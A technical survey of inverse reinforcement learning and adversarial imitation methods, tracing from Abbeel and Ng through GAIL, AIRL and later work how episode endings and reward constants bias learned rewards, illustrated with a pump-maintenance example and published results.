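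The loop produces a collection of policies, which Abbeel and Ng suggest using in one of two ways. The designer can inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one, which is an informal reward query. Otherwise, the learner can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each trajectory. A half-and-half mixture of always servicing and always running is worth about 6.6 on average, but an owner with a single pump gets either 8 or 5.3, because there is only one trajectory and one draw. The learner can avoid the single draw by using a policy that randomises at every step and has the same feature expectations, but this policy still matches the expert only on average over possible histories.

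Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm takes the transition probabilities as known and has no step for testing policies in the real environment, although The Gradient credits the paper with that procedure. Abbeel and Ng state that they do not use the demonstrations to learn the transition probabilities in their first experiment.

That experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, in which 30 per cent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The grid had 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward. The learner came close to the expert's performance after far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions. Each demonstration began in a cell chosen uniformly at random, so the data covered the grid much more evenly than one long run would have, because the expert heads for the rewarded regions and stays there.

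In the second experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car on a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. For each style, the researchers then solved 30 control problems and chose one of the resulting policies by inspection.

| Driving style | Time in collision, driver | Time in collision, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
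| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty (hits as many cars as possible) | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, avoiding cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right side off-road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The learner roughly reproduced each driving style, but in the nasty style it spent 32 per cent of its time in the middle lane, compared with the driver's 47 per cent. The learned weights mostly make sense, but those for the driver who ignored other cars slightly reward collisions. Abbeel and Ng could not score the results against a true reward because nobody had written one down for these styles.

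This experiment did not follow the sampling scheme in the theory. For each driving style, the learner had one unbroken drive of 1,200 samples. The published lane and collision figures match simple counts out of 1,200, with no discounting from a starting state. Such a plain average is informative because similar traffic situations kept recurring. The simulator also had no traps, since a car could hit others for 6 per cent of the drive and carry on.

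### A probability for each reward

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) keep all the candidate rewards and assign each a probability, starting from a prior distribution and updating it with every observed choice. They assume that the expert in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to e^{αQ\*(s,a)}, where Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and α expresses how reliably the expert picks good actions. The expert may therefore make mistakes, but its policy must stay the same over time.

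The data are pairs of states and actions, and the calculation does not depend on where a run began, so a single unbroken recording is enough. But the dynamics must be fully known, because the method computes Q\* for each candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, makes a small random change to the reward and checks whether the current policy is still optimal. If it is not, the sampler solves the decision problem again, starting from the old policy. The best policy for the average of the sampled rewards minimises the expected loss. Ramachandran and Amir also show that, when the expert is optimal and its policy is fully known, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward under a prior that favours values near zero.

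On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates of both the reward and the policy were considerably better than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. Most of the computation goes into solving the decision problem repeatedly. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler that has much simpler steps and also handles continuous state spaces.

More data from the same state do not always improve the reward estimate. Suppose the reward for servicing the pump is fixed at 0.8 and α = 1. If running is worth 1, the model gives the owner a 63 per cent chance of servicing on any day, and if running is worth 0.5, the chance rises to 73 per cent. A hundred straight days of servicing then favour 0.5 over the true value of 1 by about 8 million to one. With α = 10, the same record favours 0.5 by only 1.7 to one. Unless α is high enough, an owner who services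 the pump every day will therefore lead the model to underestimate the reward for running it.

### Taxi trips and their destinations

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that Abbeel and Ng leave a choice open. If the expert behaves imperfectly, many different mixtures of policies match its features, and nothing says which to use. They apply the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that commits itself to as little as possible beyond the data. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives a path ζ the probability

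$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^{\top} f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where f_ζ is the sum of the features along the path, θ holds the weights, and Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible paths. Two routes with equal rewards are equally likely. If one costs 2 and the other 3, drivers take them with probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent.

The learner adjusts θ to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The gradient is the expert's average feature counts minus the counts that the current weights predict:

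$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_{s} D_s f_s$$

Here D_s is the expected number of visits to state s. If taxi drivers cover ten miles of motorway per trip and the model predicts eight, the motorway weight rises. A backward pass from the possible ends of a path computes the probability of each action, and a forward pass from the start adds up the visits. The two passes use every transition probability. The backward pass closely resembles a standard method for solving an MDP, so each gradient step still takes about as much computation as solving the whole MDP.

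They tested the method on the routes of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road map supplied the dynamics, so the learner did not need to drive. Its states were more than 300,000 road segments, and its actions were 900,000 possible transitions between them. Given the origin and destination of a trip it had not seen, the model predicted the most likely route.

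| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based (choice rule as in the Bayesian method) | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Cheapest route, action-based weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gain over the best alternative is about one percentage point in distance matched and two in the share of trips closely matched. Ziebart and colleagues report that the gain is statistically significant and attribute part of it to how the action-based model splits probability at each junction. If one of two turnings later forks, the three resulting routes get 50, 25 and 25 per cent, even when they are equally good. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), also uses the model to predict a driver's next turn and the destination of an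 unfinished trip.

A taxi's working day is a continuing process, and its GPS record is not divided into episodes. The researchers split the record into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab stopped for long enough, then discarded about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic. They treated each remaining trip as a separate decision problem whose destination was an absorbing state, where the driver incurs no further cost. All these problems share one set of weights. A cab circling in search of a fare has no such destination, so its driver's preferences would be hard to fit into the model.

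### Loops that cost something and still multiply

The destination also helps to keep Z finite. Suppose a driver at a junction can go straight to the destination, or take either of two loops that lead back to the same junction, each with a reward of −0.5. There are 2ⁿ different paths with n loops, and each has a weight of e^{−0.5n} relative to driving straight there. Their combined weight is

$$\left(2e^{-0.5}\right)^n\approx 1.21^n$$

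which grows with n. The sum over all n is infinite, and the model assigns no probabilities at all, although every loop has a negative reward. Another loop costs 0.5 but doubles the number of paths, and in this model a doubling offsets a cost of ln 2, or about 0.69. Cutting the sum off at a large fixed horizon, as the algorithm does, always gives a number. In this example, however, that number grows by about 21 per cent with each extra loop allowed, so the result depends on the cut-off.

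Ziebart and colleagues noted that Z can diverge even when all rewards are negative, but that the best-fitting weights keep it finite if the recorded trips reach their destinations in a finite number of steps. At the junction, if each loop costs c, the average number of loops is q/(1 − q), with q = 2e^{−c}. If drivers average one loop before arriving, the estimated cost is 1.39 per loop, and if they average nine, it is 0.80. As the average grows, the estimate falls towards 0.69, where Z stops converging. If a driver never arrives, the model has no solution. The estimated reward therefore depends partly on when trips end, and a continuing task has no endings to observe.

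Ziebart and colleagues handle random outcomes with an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. In the backward pass, the learner averages the exponentials of future rewards instead of the rewards. Suppose a working pump is worth 8 and a broken one nothing. An ordinary decision-maker would count a one-in-ten chance of a breakdown as a loss of 0.8. In the approximate model the loss is −ln(0.9 + 0.1e^{−8}), or about 0.105, and it would barely change if the pump were worth a million. An observer using this model on a careful owner would conclude that running the pump brings little reward, because the model almost ignores the risk of a breakdown, which is the real reason for the owner's caution.

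Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, extended the approach to random dynamics, and the version that became standard uses causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference. The ordinary entropy of a trajectory includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the expert's own choices, given what the expert knows at the time:

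$$H=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

With this change, the breakdown counts as a loss of 0.8 again. It does nothing for the junction by itself, because the loops have certain outcomes and the two kinds of entropy then coincide. The factor γᵗ makes the difference there. Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, maximise discounted causal entropy while matching discounted feature totals, and obtain what they call soft Bellman policies:

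$$V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big)$$

The expert chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its discounted sum of rewards. Suppose a driver at a junction can go straight to the destination, which earns 0, or loop back to the junction. Without discounting, the junction's value V would have to satisfy V = ln(1 + 1.21e^V), where the 1 comes from driving straight and the 1.21e^V from looping. This has no solution because the right side is always larger than the left. At γ = 0.9 there is a solution, V ≈ 2.66, so the probabilities are well defined. The predicted behaviour is still not sensible, because the driver leaves the junction on only 7 per cent of visits and takes about 13 loops on average.

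Apart from a constant, this is the equation Rust solved for Zurcher's buses in 1987, with the entropy term replacing his unobserved random payoffs. Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018), in *Infinite Time Horizon Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that both the discounted problem and a version based on long-run averages can be reformulated as convex problems, which makes them efficient to solve. For the discounted problem, they also give an algorithm that does not depend on a particular model of the environment. Both papers use a small queueing network inspired by air traffic management as their test case. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) also starts from causal entropy and an infinite discounted sum.

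### Infinite sums and fresh starts

Most of these methods add up rewards over an infinite future, yet several still rely on resets. They compute discounted feature totals from a starting state, and at γ = 0.9 the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight. If someone had recorded a pump every day since 1998, the standard estimate would rest almost entirely on the first six weeks. A longer recording would hardly improve it, so the observer needs more runs from a starting state. Abbeel and Ng truncate each trajectory once the remaining steps can change the total by at most ε. A learner that estimates its own policies by simulation also needs a reset for each simulated run.

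Only the linear programme for a known policy and the Bayesian method do without separate runs, and both require the full transition probabilities.

| Method | Knowledge of the environment | Data from the expert | Main computation | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, known policy | all transition probabilities | the action in every state | one linear programme | none |
| Ng and Russell, recordings | a simulator with resets | runs from one starting state | a full reinforcement learning problem per pass | for the expert and the learner |
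| Abbeel and Ng | transition probabilities or a simulator | runs from a common starting distribution; one long run in the driving test | a full reinforcement learning problem per pass | for the expert in theory, and for the learner if it simulates |
| Ramachandran and Amir | all transition probabilities | state and action pairs from an unchanging policy | a new solution whenever the optimal policy changes | none |
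| Ziebart and colleagues, maximum entropy | all transition probabilities | trips that reach a known destination | a backward and a forward pass per gradient step | one for each trip |
| Bloem and Bambos, discounted causal entropy | transition probabilities or a simulator | discounted feature totals from a starting state | a soft Bellman problem per gradient step | for the expert, and for the learner if it simulates |

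## How the end of an episode gives away the reward, from 2016

In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL). The method learns from a few recordings of an expert and needs a simulator to practise in, but not transition probabilities. The learner receives no reward and cannot question the expert. But many simulators end the episode when a robot falls over or reaches its goal, so episode length depends on what the learner does. Later experiments showed that a learner can pick up a good part of some tasks from these endings, without any demonstrations. Tasks that never end don't provide this clue, so good results on tasks that end may not carry over to them.

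### Telling the learner from the expert

Ho and Ermon show that maximum causal entropy learning, followed by reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy is close to the expert's. GAIL therefore skips the reward and matches the occupancy directly. A neural network, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and outputs D, the probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that it came from the learner.) Training repeats three steps:

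1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator to give higher outputs for the expert's pairs and lower outputs for the learner's.
3. Improve the policy a little by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − D) as the reward.

In symbols, with H for the causal entropy and λ for its weight, the method looks for

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

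Once the two occupancies are equal, the best discriminator can only guess, and it outputs 0.5 for everything.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using expert recordings of about 50 steps each. On most of the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On Humanoid it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 per cent. However, GAIL needed a lot of practice, making about as many environment queries as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

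A discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere is useless as a reward for a new task. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, or AIRL, therefore build a reward into the discriminator:

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The function f combines g, the learned reward, with h, which captures the value that a state has only because of the training environment's dynamics. Separating g from h lets g be reused when the environment changes. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged robot, disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The new policy scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's original policy.

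They prove that g equals the true reward plus an unknown constant, under conditions that include deterministic dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state. They treat the constant as harmless, reasoning that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true only if the learner's behaviour cannot affect how long the task lasts.

### Subtracting 0.9 from every reward

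In the pump example, servicing earns 0.8, running earns 1 and a broken pump earns 0. Subtracting 0.9 from each gives −0.1, 0.1 and −0.9. Suppose that a broken pump stays broken and keeps costing 0.9 a step. At γ = 0.9 it is then worth −9, and always servicing is worth −0.1 × 10 = −1. Always running satisfies

$$V = 0.1 + 0.9\,\big(0.9V + 0.1\times(-9)\big)$$

which gives about −3.74. Both policies are worth exactly 9 less than before, so servicing is still better by 2.74.

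Now suppose a breakdown ends the episode, so no later rewards count. Servicing is still worth −1, because it never ends the episode. The value of running satisfies V = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives 0.53. The best policy is now to run the pump until it breaks. With the original rewards, it made no difference whether a breakdown ended the episode.

In general, adding a constant c to every reward changes the value of a policy by c times the discounted number of steps it lasts. If T is the number of steps before the end,

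$$V_c^{\pi}=V^{\pi}+c\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

In a task that never ends, the last term is c/(1 − γ) for every policy, so it cancels when policies are compared. In the version that ends, the term is 10c for servicing and 5.26c for running, so subtracting more than 0.58 from every reward reverses the order of the two policies. A learner could therefore recover the differences between all the pump's rewards exactly and still choose to break the pump.

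### Paid to survive, or to finish

GAIL's reward also has a built-in position relative to zero. D lies between 0 and 1, so −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D, which some versions of GAIL use instead, is always negative. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every pair. The reward is then the same at every step, and only the length of the episode matters. For a pump whose breakdown ends the episode:

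| Reward | Per step at D = 0.5 | Always servicing | Always running |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 6.93 | 3.65 |
| log D | −0.69 | −6.93 | −3.65 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the positive reward, the learner services the pump as the owner does, without having seen the owner. With the negative reward, it breaks the pump as soon as it can. If the episode continued after the pump broke, with the same reward per step, the two values in each row would be equal and the learner would have no reason to prefer either policy.

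Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, ran this experiment on Hopper, whose episode ends when it falls. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, which made the reward constant, and gave the learner no demonstrations. The learner still scored about 1,000 per episode, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved with demonstrations. Staying upright for longer earns Hopper more of the constant reward and also more of the true reward.

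When the expert wants to finish quickly, the same positive reward can reward the learner for delaying. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal, in which the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Suppose the learner goes to the second state, back to the first, to the second again and then to the goal. The best discriminator for these two policies outputs 0.5 for the move to the second state, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. With γ = 0.99 and natural logarithms, the expert's path has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The learner's path has a return of 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44, so the learner has no incentive to stop taking the detour.

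Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that a perfect discriminator would not help. Let it give a reward R for every expert action and 0 for anything else. At the last step before the goal, the learner can take the expert's action, earn R and finish. It can also put this off forever by alternating wrong and right actions, which earns R at every second step:

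$$\gamma R+\gamma^3R+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}R$$

This is at least R whenever γ ≥ 0.618, and most researchers set γ close to 1.

Kostrikov and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. They recorded 600 demonstrations from people using a virtual reality headset. With the positive reward and no correction, the learner failed completely.

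### A reward for the state after the end

An algorithm that gives no reward after the end has in effect decided that an ended episode is worth zero. Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn this value too. They append to every finished recording an absorbing state, which leads only to itself, and mark it with an extra input that is 1 after the end and 0 before. The discriminator sees this state in both the expert's and the learner's data and assigns it a reward like any other. If that reward is b per step, everything from the last real step T onwards is worth

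$$r(s_T,a_T)+\gamma b+\gamma^2 b+\gamma^3 b+\dots$$

In the arm tasks, the expert's recordings reach the absorbing state early, so a learner that wanders has too few absorbing steps and gains by finishing. The pump owner's recordings contain no absorbing state, so the discriminator gives that state a low reward and the learner no longer gains by breaking the pump. The correction therefore treats a task that ends as one that goes on forever. This is also why the broken pump at −0.9 a step caused no reversal.

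With the correction, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks from the human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues also stored and reused old experience, which cut the number of environment queries by a factor of about ten on average. GAIL needed as few as 200 recorded steps from the expert but up to 25 million steps of practice. With a million steps each, the new method did better than GAIL on every standard task they tested.

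The absorbing state repeats forever, so its value is b/(1 − γ). Kostrikov and colleagues tried using this formula directly and found it much less stable than learning the value step by step. *LS-IQ* (2023) uses the formula in a different algorithm. It also criticizes an earlier method, IQ-Learn, for assuming that absorbing states have zero value, an assumption that can bring the bias back.

### More than one way to finish

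The correction uses the same marked state for every ending, whether the episode succeeds or fails. In a task with lava and a goal, reaching either one ends the episode and leads to that state. At γ = 0.99, about 90 per cent of the discounted time in a ten-step episode comes after its end, and a learner that matches the expert there may neglect the ten steps before. Jena and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds, with 1,000 expert recordings of about ten steps each. The table gives the percentage of test runs that succeeded.

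| Task | What ends the episode | −log(1 − D) | log D | Constant log 0.5 | Absorbing-state correction | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | the goal | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DoorKey | the goal, behind a locked door | 0 | 100 | 25 | 83 | 100 |
| GoToDoor | any of four doors; only red counts | 0 | 93 | 38 | 26 | 97 |
| RedBlueDoors | the blue door; red should come first | 0 | 83 | 0 | 70 | 91 |
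| DistShift | the goal or lava | 0 | 85 | 65 | 76 | 97 |

With the constant reward, the learner solves the empty room without any demonstrations, because reaching the goal is the only way to stop the penalties. In GoToDoor it heads for the nearest door, which is the red one about a quarter of the time. (Jena and colleagues report 25 per cent success in their text but 38 in their table.) The absorbing-state correction does no better there. However, Jena and colleagues used their own version of the correction, which learned only from fresh experience, so slower training may partly explain the result.

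They recommend the reward in the last column, which can be positive or negative. If a perfect discriminator gives R for each expert action and −R for any other, the agent gains nothing by looping or stopping early. The advantage over log D is small on some tasks, and each figure comes from 60 runs of only three trained policies. AIRL uses the same reward, and Kostrikov and colleagues observed that early in training, the policy is so easy to tell from the expert that its rewards are mostly negative, which leads the policy to end episodes early. Jena and colleagues did not test tasks such as Hopper, where ending early is a failure.

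In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (2022), Amanda Dsouza removed the expert's data from GAIL's training, leaving a discriminator that gave a negative reward for everything. From images alone, this learner quickly solved several grid worlds and three-dimensional mazes on which a proper version of GAIL failed. It did not learn a task with both lava and a goal. Dsouza also tried several constant rewards, but none of them worked, so how much a learner gains from the endings seems to depend on details of the training.

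### Taking the endings out

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already noticed that the end of an episode gives an agent information about the task even when the reward is hidden. They were training agents from human judgements about pairs of short video clips and wanted the agents to have no other guidance. In the simulated robot tasks, they replaced the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or an episode ended, so it effectively experienced one continuous episode even though the game still reset. They also blacked out the score on the screen.

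Christiano and colleagues' method also leaves a constant unknown. Adding the same amount to every reward raises the totals of two equally long clips equally, so comparing them cannot determine the constant. They shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero, which is safe if every episode has the same length. It would not have been safe for the pump. If the data came from a policy of always servicing, the shift would subtract 0.8 from every reward. Servicing would then be worth 0 and running 1.05 if a breakdown ended the episode.

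The developers of imitation, an open-source library that includes GAIL and AIRL, also recommend testing such methods on tasks with a fixed number of steps. By default, the library raises an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or Christiano and colleagues' method on anything else. The developers point out that in two popular tests, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill, a learner needs only a single bit, the sign of the reward. A companion project, seals, offers fixed-length versions of many standard tasks. Dsouza notes that these versions can leave it unclear what an agent should do after it reaches the goal.

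The developers think the absorbing-state correction lets every algorithm exploit the leak equally well but does not stop it. In the pump example, the extra input marks every breakdown. A discriminator could learn from this input alone that the mark never appears in the owner's recordings, and the learner would then service the pump to avoid the mark. Someone designed the rule that produces the mark, and a new real-world task may not have such a rule.

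Fixed-length episodes remove this clue, but they still end in a reset. A learner that breaks the pump on day 3 of a 100-day episode loses 97 days and then gets a new pump. The imitation library does not support infinite-horizon tasks. Its developers say that many of the algorithms do not easily carry over to these tasks, and that much of the code for logging and computing rewards assumes that an episode ends.

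### Endings as evidence

*TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) openly uses the information in endings. It learns a reward from whether an attempt succeeded and how close each state was to the end of the attempt. The paper defines a trap as a set of states that contains no goal and that no action can leave, such as the states after a robot pushes an object off the table. It also uses the term more loosely for states that only a good policy can escape.

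The learner starts with successful demonstrations and adds its own attempts, including the failures. It assumes that the last state of a failed attempt is probably a trap and that earlier states are less likely to be one. In an attempt of T steps, the state at step t gets the weight

$$w(t)=1-\left(1-\frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}\right)^{t}$$

where α controls how sharply the weight rises. With T = 10 and α = 0.5, the weights at steps 2, 5 and 10 are 0.02, 0.33 and 1. A neural network then learns to predict w(t) for states in successful attempts and −w(t) for states in failures. The learner trains a policy on these predictions, makes new attempts and repeats the process.

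Li and colleagues compared TW-CRL with six other methods on eight tasks. TW-CRL had the best average score on seven and was practically tied for the best on the eighth. In a maze with hidden traps it scored 201, compared with 114 for GAIL, the next best. In another maze, its reward let the agent try a shortcut that was not in any demonstration. Part of this advantage probably comes from the labels, since GAIL and AIRL are not told which of their own attempts failed. The agent also has to fall into traps to learn about them, so the method depends on resets.

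For continuing tasks, Li and colleagues propose cutting the experience into pieces of T steps and counting a piece as a success if its total reward exceeds a threshold. This requires querying the reward, which inverse reinforcement learning is meant to avoid. The weights also lose their meaning, because nothing special happens at a cut. If someone cut a pump's record every 100 days, day 100 would get a weight of 1 and day 1 a weight near 0, even if the pump was in the same condition on both days.

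*Arrive and Survive* (2026) also treats failure as a useful signal. It uses the states that appear later in recordings to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a goal. If failures cut some recordings short, this estimate is too high unless it includes the chance of surviving. The correction requires only a record of whether each episode ended in failure, and it improved both survival and success at reaching goals. It does not directly cover costs that don't end the episode, such as those of a broken pump that stays in place.

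### A simple ending and a complex goal

A leak matters less when it reveals only a small part of the task. The imitation developers allow an exception when the ending is trivial and the goal is not. Their example is a robot whose job is to solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if it falls over. The robot could learn from the ending that it should stay upright, but not that it should solve the cube. They still want researchers to disclose the leak prominently.

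Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show what a learner does with only this kind of signal. A supervisor watches a simulated lunar lander and presses an emergency stop when it descends too fast near the ground. An existing method that learns only to avoid the stops keeps the lander away from the ground altogether. If the supervisor stopped every action that differed from the best one, avoiding stops would determine the whole policy. With weaker signals, many bad policies avoid stops as well as a good one does. The paper's own method therefore starts from a policy that already contains some information about the task, possibly from demonstrations, and changes it to reduce the number of stops.

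There is also direct evidence that adversarial methods learn from demonstrations as well as from episode endings. HalfCheetah ends only at its time limit, so staying alive earns nothing extra. In Fu and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, GAIL scored 1,643 and AIRL 1,840, compared with 1,811 for the expert and 988 for a random policy. In Jena and colleagues' DoorKey task, agents trained with the constant penalty succeeded 25 per cent of the time, while those trained with the same kind of reward and demonstrations always succeeded, so the demonstrations account for most of the result. In the empty room, the demonstrations added nothing. Reporting the score of a constant reward next to that of the full method takes little extra work and helps tell these cases apart.

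Even a method that passes this test was trained in an environment that somebody kept resetting. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) points out that without resets, a learner that runs any steady risk of an irreversible failure will eventually suffer one with probability 1. The learner may also be unable to detect the failure. Once an object has fallen out of a robot's reach and come to rest, every new observation is the same as the last, so a classifier that looks for irreversible changes in the sequence cannot distinguish this from an object lying where it should be.

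## One human, many tasks, 2016 to 2017

Observing an expert in one environment leaves many rewards possible, no matter how long the observation lasts. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed observing the same expert in other environments as well. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) had the learner act as well as watch. The learner performs a series of tasks for one person, who steps in only when it does badly. They prove that the number of mistakes is bounded even if the number of tasks is not.

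### Moving the walls

Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y, which it visits only when y lies on a shortest path to x. Suppose the observer then moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y and stays there. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the reward at y must be at least 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of the reward at x.

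They call ambiguity experimental if observing the agent in another environment could remove it, and representational if two rewards produce the same behaviour in every environment. For example, adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, never changes the agent's behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere also remains consistent with the observed behaviour after any number of experiments.

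If the observer can choose any transition probabilities, a procedure can remove all the experimental ambiguity. The observer first lets the agent choose between pairs of states and finds the best and worst states by elimination. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. The odds at which the agent switches give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment halves the remaining range of possible rewards for every state at once, so reaching an accuracy of ε for d states takes on the order of log(d/ε) experiments.

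Real observers have fewer options, so Amin and Singh proposed a greedy rule for them, which is to pick the environment that would rule out the most candidate rewards if each environment produced its least informative outcome. They tested it on mazes of 10 by 10 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. Repeated experiments with well-chosen mazes identified the rewards much better.

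Later researchers took up the idea of choosing the environment. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) selects environments for demonstrations so that the learned reward still works when the dynamics change. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), the learner acts alongside the human, and its policy determines the environment the human faces in each episode. The robot in *CRED* (2026) picks an environment, generates two trajectories in it and asks a person which is better, so it needs reward queries.

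### A private reward and a known one

Amin and colleagues split the reward into two parts. The expert's private reward θ\* stays the same in every task and covers things like safety and courtesy. Each task adds a reward R that the agent knows, such as one for parking in a tight space. An agent that optimised only R might park neatly but box in the neighbouring cars. The expert wants the best policy for θ\* + R.

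All tasks share the same states, actions and discount factor. Their dynamics and starting states may differ, but the agent knows them. *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, 2018) also lets tasks arrive one after another without a known end, but each task has its own reward, built from shared components, and the agent receives several demonstrations of every task.

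A single task is not enough to identify θ\*. In the pump example, any reward of up to 1.52 for running fitted the owner's behaviour. Two rewards are equivalent only if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task, and Amin and colleagues prove that they do so exactly when they differ by a constant.

One direction is already familiar: unless episodes can end early, adding the same amount to every reward raises the value of every policy equally.

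For the other direction, suppose θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant. Then θ − θ′ takes different values in some two states, i and j. Setting the task reward to R = −θ′ makes every policy equally good for someone with reward θ′. In an environment where the agent can stay in i or move to j, and cannot leave j, someone with reward θ strictly prefers one of these options, so the optimal policies differ.

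Knowing the reward R also fixes the scale of θ\*. If θ\* were twice as large, the expert would give up twice as much of R to satisfy it, and this would show in some task. The 2016 version has no R, so the scale remains unknown. Amin and colleagues remove the constant by setting the private reward of one reference state to zero, and they assume all the others lie between −1 and 1.

### Four demonstrations

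When the agent may choose the tasks, it can find θ\* by binary search. In every state except the reference state, one action keeps the expert where it is and the other moves it permanently to the reference state. The expert stays in state s if θ\*(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. The agent first sets R to zero, which reveals the sign of each private reward. It then sets each R(s) to minus the midpoint of the range in which θ\*(s) could still lie, and repeats.

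After n demonstrations, the middle of each range is within 1/2ⁿ of the true reward, so four demonstrations are enough for an accuracy of 0.1, regardless of the number of states. To reach an accuracy of ε, the agent needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations.

The number is so small because each demonstration shows the agent what the expert would do from every state. The agent sees the expert's occupancy in a task that starts from a random state. A single recorded run would show what the expert does from only one starting state.

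The agent may not be free to build such an environment. If the environment is fixed and the agent can choose only R, what it can learn depends on how much the available policies differ. Amin and colleagues measure this by a number they call the spread, which is zero if some change to θ\* would affect the values of all policies equally. With K policies, a series of on the order of d² log(d/ε) suitable task rewards can locate each of the d unknown rewards to within

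$$\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\text{spread}}$$

The agent sets R to minus its current estimate, which makes every policy equally good if the estimate is correct. If the expert strictly prefers one policy, the estimate is wrong. In the pump example, suppose only the reward for running is unknown. A policy of always running the pump spends 53 per cent of discounted time running a working pump, and a policy of always servicing it spends none, so the estimate is accurate to within ε/0.53, or 1.9ε. If running broke the pump half the time, the share would fall to 18 per cent and the estimate would be accurate only to within 5.5ε.

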